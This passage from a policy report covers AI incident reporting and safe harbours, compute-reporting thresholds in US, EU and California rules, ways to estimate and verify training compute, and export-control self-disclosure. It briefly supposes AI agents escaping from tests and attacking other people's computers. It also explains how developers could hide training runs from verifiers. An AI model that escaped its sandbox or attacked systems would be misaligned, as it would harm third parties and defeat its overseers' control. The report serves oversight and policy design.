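Fear of legal liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports in lawsuits. Doctors might not do what they said, and a company with a legal department might respond differently. Firms that fear lawsuits may also write less down, leaving less for them to report or for investigators to find.

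The argument against a safe harbour is that it could protect carelessness. If a developer could run a dangerous test, report the result and escape all consequences, it would have less reason to pay for a secure sandbox. The people whose computers its agents attacked would bear part of the harm.

A narrower rule would bar the attorney general from using a company's notice against it but still allow a case based on evidence from victims, employees or logs. The state would give up very little when nobody else would have discovered the incident, because it would have had no case without the report. If the incident were an attack on another company, the state could still sue on the victim's evidence. The protection would have to exclude deliberate violations and false reports, and the developer would have to fix the problem and let someone check the repair. The FAA's experience with airlines suggests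 that officials may accept a promise of repair and never follow up.

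## Reporting the computing power used to train AI

An AI developer knows roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, because it had to pay for it, whereas it may not notice that one of its agents has escaped from a test. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders also have a better chance of checking this number than of finding a hidden incident, since a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips and as much electricity as a town.

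Governments use training compute to decide which developers to watch. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. The measure is crude because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a dangerous model that would once have exceeded a threshold may eventually fall below it.

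A full report would give the number and type of chips, the dates of the training run, and the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieved. A regulator could use these figures to calculate the total number of operations and compare it with an estimate based on the model's size and training text. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer's chips performed twice that many, the developer should be able to explain why.

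### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States had a reporting duty for just over a year. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report how they protected the model, what their safety tests had found, and the location and capacity of very large computing clusters.

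In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the reporting duty lapsed.

BIS had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month, which controlled exports of AI chips and models. As AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) explains, it used an adjustable compute threshold to decide which models needed export controls. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

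The European Union's AI Act now requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP in training a model, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the training compute and give the figure to the Commission on request. The Commission's guidelines allow an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. American companies that offer their models in Europe must comply too.

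California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to the text in AGORA. The law does not require developers to report this total. They must publish a report with each new model, but it covers matters such as the model's languages and intended uses, not its training compute. Each developer therefore decides for itself whether the law applies. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

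| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Reporting of compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Training runs and large clusters | Lapsed |
| US proposed rule, 2024 | 10^26 | The same, every quarter | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice within two weeks, figure on request | Mandatory |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None | Other duties mandatory, publishing the figure voluntary |

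### What an outsider can estimate

Suppose chip orders and satellite images suggest that a developer trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the regulator guesses that utilisation was 40 percent. The total is then

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The regulator can't observe utilisation, so it should try other values of it. The table gives the results in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold is 1 and the Californian threshold is 10.

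| Chips | 30% utilisation | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 30,000 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 45,000 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |

All nine results are far above the European threshold, so the Commission could ask any of these developers why it had not sent a notification. A Californian official could be fairly sure that the run with 20,000 chips was below SB 53's threshold and that the run with 45,000 was above it. Whether the run with 30,000 chips was above the threshold depends on the utilisation, which only the developer knows.

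Other unknowns can matter more. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but less precisely. If 10^15 is the 16-bit speed and the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the 20,000 chips performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and crossed the Californian threshold. But the developer may have used the chips for half of the 90 days to answer users' questions, which does not count as training.

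Developers can also count operations in two ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's AI development, distinguishes the operations a model needs from those the hardware performs. It notes that the two counts typically differ because chips repeat some calculations during training. This repetition saves memory and can raise the total by up to about a third. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 operations could then take more than 10^26 to train, so a threshold should specify which count applies.

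### Records that already exist

A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. They cost almost nothing to collect, because the provider keeps them anyway. But they do not show what the customer did with the chips. A customer who rented 20,000 chips might have trained one large model or fifty small ones.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That proposal was also not yet a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

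The BIS rule of November 19, 2026, which restricts remote access to advanced chips, is now the closest thing to third-party reporting. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy these chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide substantial computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

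To show that it had no such knowledge, an exporter must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter keeps the records, so BIS does not automatically receive a list of customers the way a tax office receives a list of accounts.

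The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. A chip like the one in the example scores about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the training thresholds do, but only if they have ties to particular countries, and it does not require information about what they train.

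Chip makers' sales records can be used to rule out some training runs. A company with only 5,000 of these chips, running at 50 percent utilisation, would perform about 7.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, too few to train a model above the Californian threshold. This works only if the company has no other chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Sales records would have placed the chips in those servers in the wrong country. If the servers cost $40,000 for each chip inside them, the scheme involved more than 60,000 chips, three times as many as the cluster in the example.

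Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 20,000 chips draw 30 megawatts, and the local power company will know about it. Asking power companies to name their largest customers would be a cheap way to find undeclared data centres, though it could miss those with their own gas turbines. Electricity use is a poor measure of training compute, because chips also draw power when they serve users and newer chips perform more operations with the same amount of electricity.

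Inspectors can remove one of the largest uncertainties from the estimate by visiting the site and counting the chips, but this takes more staff. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries, nearly all of them after delivery. Its officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. According to testimony by the head of BIS in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), there were 25 of these officers in July 2026, so each averaged about 65 checks if the number had not changed much. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips. An inspector who confirms that a chip is in its rack also learns nothing about what it computes.

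### Evidence from the chips themselves

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' reports of the computing power they use to train AI. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, get a record of the training run from the developer, and repeat short parts of the run to check that it produced those fingerprints.

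Random sampling works well because a large run uses many chips. Suppose a developer with 20,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared run. If inspectors pick 50 chips at random, and the saved fingerprints are reliable, they have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one that took part. The method also requires good sales records, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about, and fingerprints that the developer can't tamper with.

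Later proposals are meant to account for everything the chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that would issue a receipt for each job. A developer could use the receipts to prove that none of its jobs belonged to a training run above the threshold, and that the jobs together used the full capacity of its data centres. The receipts need not reveal the details of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler version in which data centre operators keep a register of jobs and a data centre trusted by both sides reruns some of them.

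The accounts do not have to be perfect. If they cover 95 percent of the time on 20,000 chips over 90 days, the remaining time is enough for an undisclosed run of only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. With 80 percent coverage, it is enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold.

A developer could also hide a training run by understating its chips' utilisation. It might declare a run of 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP and say that its 20,000 chips ran at 30 percent utilisation for the whole 90 days. If they actually reached 50 percent, the declared run took only 54 days, and the remaining 36 days were enough for a secret run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A register of jobs would still look complete. To catch this, a verifier would have to measure the chips' activity independently, for example with sensors outside the chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests.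 Alternatively, it could repeat part of the declared run to see how fast it goes.

Another approach is to prevent some chips from joining a large training run. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, so small groups of chips with only a slow connection to the outside cannot easily work with other groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any secrets. But much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, which needs less communication, so slow connections may restrict it less.

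Most of the hardware that could verify these reports is not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers could soon build verification hardware on secure features that commercial chips already have, but making it withstand determined cheating still requires research. No prototype exists for a more ambitious idea, in which several parties would have to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. New hardware would also not cover chips already in use unless they could be modified.

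### Cloud providers compared with banks

Cloud providers seem well suited to the role that foreign banks played in the Swiss tax amnesty, because a provider that only rents out chips gains little by helping a customer hide how much computing power it used for training.

The comparison fails for many of the largest developers, which train on their own chips. Google, for example, is both a cloud provider and a developer, so it would be reporting on itself. Even when the developer is a separate company, the cloud provider may not be independent of it. Losing one depositor barely affects a bank, but a cloud provider may earn a large share of its revenue from a single AI company, or own part of it.

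A bank balance is also the figure the tax office needs, whereas rented chips are only one ingredient of training compute. Developers can also split a training run between providers. If a developer rents 15,000 chips from each of three providers in three countries and links them for one 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation, each provider sees 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the Californian threshold. The true total is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it. Splitting a run between distant sites is technically difficult, but developers have good commercial reasons to get better at it. The BIS rule partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work. An AI regulator would also need other countries to send it their data, as tax authorities now do.

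The regulator's task is easier in one respect, because it would have few companies to oversee. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to cover no more than 15. A tax office needs automatic data because it can't question millions of taxpayers, but a regulator with 15 companies could put an inspector in each. Third-party records would then matter most for finding companies the regulator didn't know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a model in which the think tank RAND recommends combining technical detection with checks on customers' identities, which supports using both inspectors and third-party records.

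### Companies that report illegal chip exports

BIS also runs a voluntary disclosure regime for companies that break export rules, including those on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the starting penalty in an ordinary case is up to half the value of the illegal sale if the company disclosed it, or up to the full value if it did not. A company that expected to pay the maximum either way would pay $50 million if it reported a $100 million sale, or $100 million if it stayed silent and was caught. Reporting would therefore be cheaper on average only if the chance of detection were above 50 percent.

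Before 2024 the limits were $125,000 and $250,000, however large the sale. The reform made penalties for big sales hundreds of times larger but left the discount at one half, so it did not change that 50 percent threshold. BIS also made silence riskier by allowing a higher penalty for a company that discovers a significant violation and deliberately hides it. If this raised the penalty to the legal maximum of twice the value of the sale, the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

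In practice, most companies that disclose pay no penalty. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases* reports that 97 percent of the disclosures BIS resolved in fiscal year 2005 ended with a warning letter or a finding of no violation. A former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) said that the vast majority still ended in warning letters. Even a small fear of being caught is therefore enough reason for a company to report an ordinary mistake.

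BIS has been stricter in cases involving both semiconductors or related goods and a restricted buyer in China or Russia. The first three cases below come from the law firm Troutman and the fourth from Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. All four companies had disclosed their own violations.

| Company | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
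|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies (2024) | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte (2026) | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Bosch (2026) | About $72 million | About $36 million | 50% |

Exyte's distributors had supplied a restricted Chinese chip maker with items such as flowmeters, which normally need no licence. The maximum penalty was $5.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*, so reporting saved Exyte money only if it would otherwise have faced at least a 26 percent chance of paying that maximum. Bosch gained more, because the Justice Department also declined to prosecute it. Troutman expects that if BIS penalises more companies that disclose, others may prefer to deal with violations internally, the export-control equivalent of quiet disclosure.

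BIS does not seem to publish a regular count of disclosures. FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS* cites an official who said around 2009 that the agency received about 200 a year. A 2007 law had raised the maximum penalty from $11,000 per violation to at least $250,000, and the official had seen no sign that this was discouraging companies from disclosing. BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) estimates that 660 people and companies will file reports, but this figure is harder to use because it includes tips about others.

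BIS reported that disclosures of serious violations rose by 80 percent in fiscal year 2023 and that companies' reports about others rose by 33 percent, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*. BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (September 2024) gave a smaller increase, nearly 30 percent, for the 12 months after BIS announced its new policies, and credited the policies. But the United States had greatly expanded its controls on Russia and on chips for China in 2022, so companies also had many more rules they could violate. Without the underlying numbers or a comparison group, the increases are weak evidence of whether companies were responding to leniency, the threat of penalties or the new rules.

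BIS's capacity to find violations has grown much more slowly than its workload. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor, which also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per enforcement officer. In July 2026 its enforcement unit had 299 positions, and Kessler asked Congress for 669. Officials who want a larger budget have a reason to describe their agency as overstretched, but Troutman adds that BIS had lost nearly all its most experienced senior staff within a year.

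Disclosures add to this workload. The former official told Export Compliance Daily that most agents who receive one "just want to get rid of it". Since 2024 BIS has tried to settle minor cases within 60 days so that its agents can spend more time on serious ones.

BIS is better at punishing the violators it finds. Its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the increase came from a few large cases. One penalty of $95 million, against the design-software company Cadence, made up almost nine-tenths of the civil total. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the head of enforcement, still told Congress that the maximum fines were too low to deter violators, who "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods through complicated international networks.

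Those smuggling networks are unlikely to report themselves to BIS. The Super Micro indictment followed a criminal investigation, and Peters described other smuggling cases in Texas and Florida that had led to arrests. The companies that report themselves are mostly established businesses with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A former official doubted that many large organisations "roll the dice" by keeping quiet. BIS therefore learns about careless exporters largely from their own reports, but has to rely on its agents, other agencies and tips to find smugglers.

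The new rule on remote access will soon test how data centres behave when reporting carries a risk. Those that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also maintains that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, although it had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. An operator that applies for a licence would therefore be disclosing deals that BIS considers violations. Some operators may end the contracts without reporting them, and others may continue without a licence, hoping that none of the 25 officials abroad will notice.
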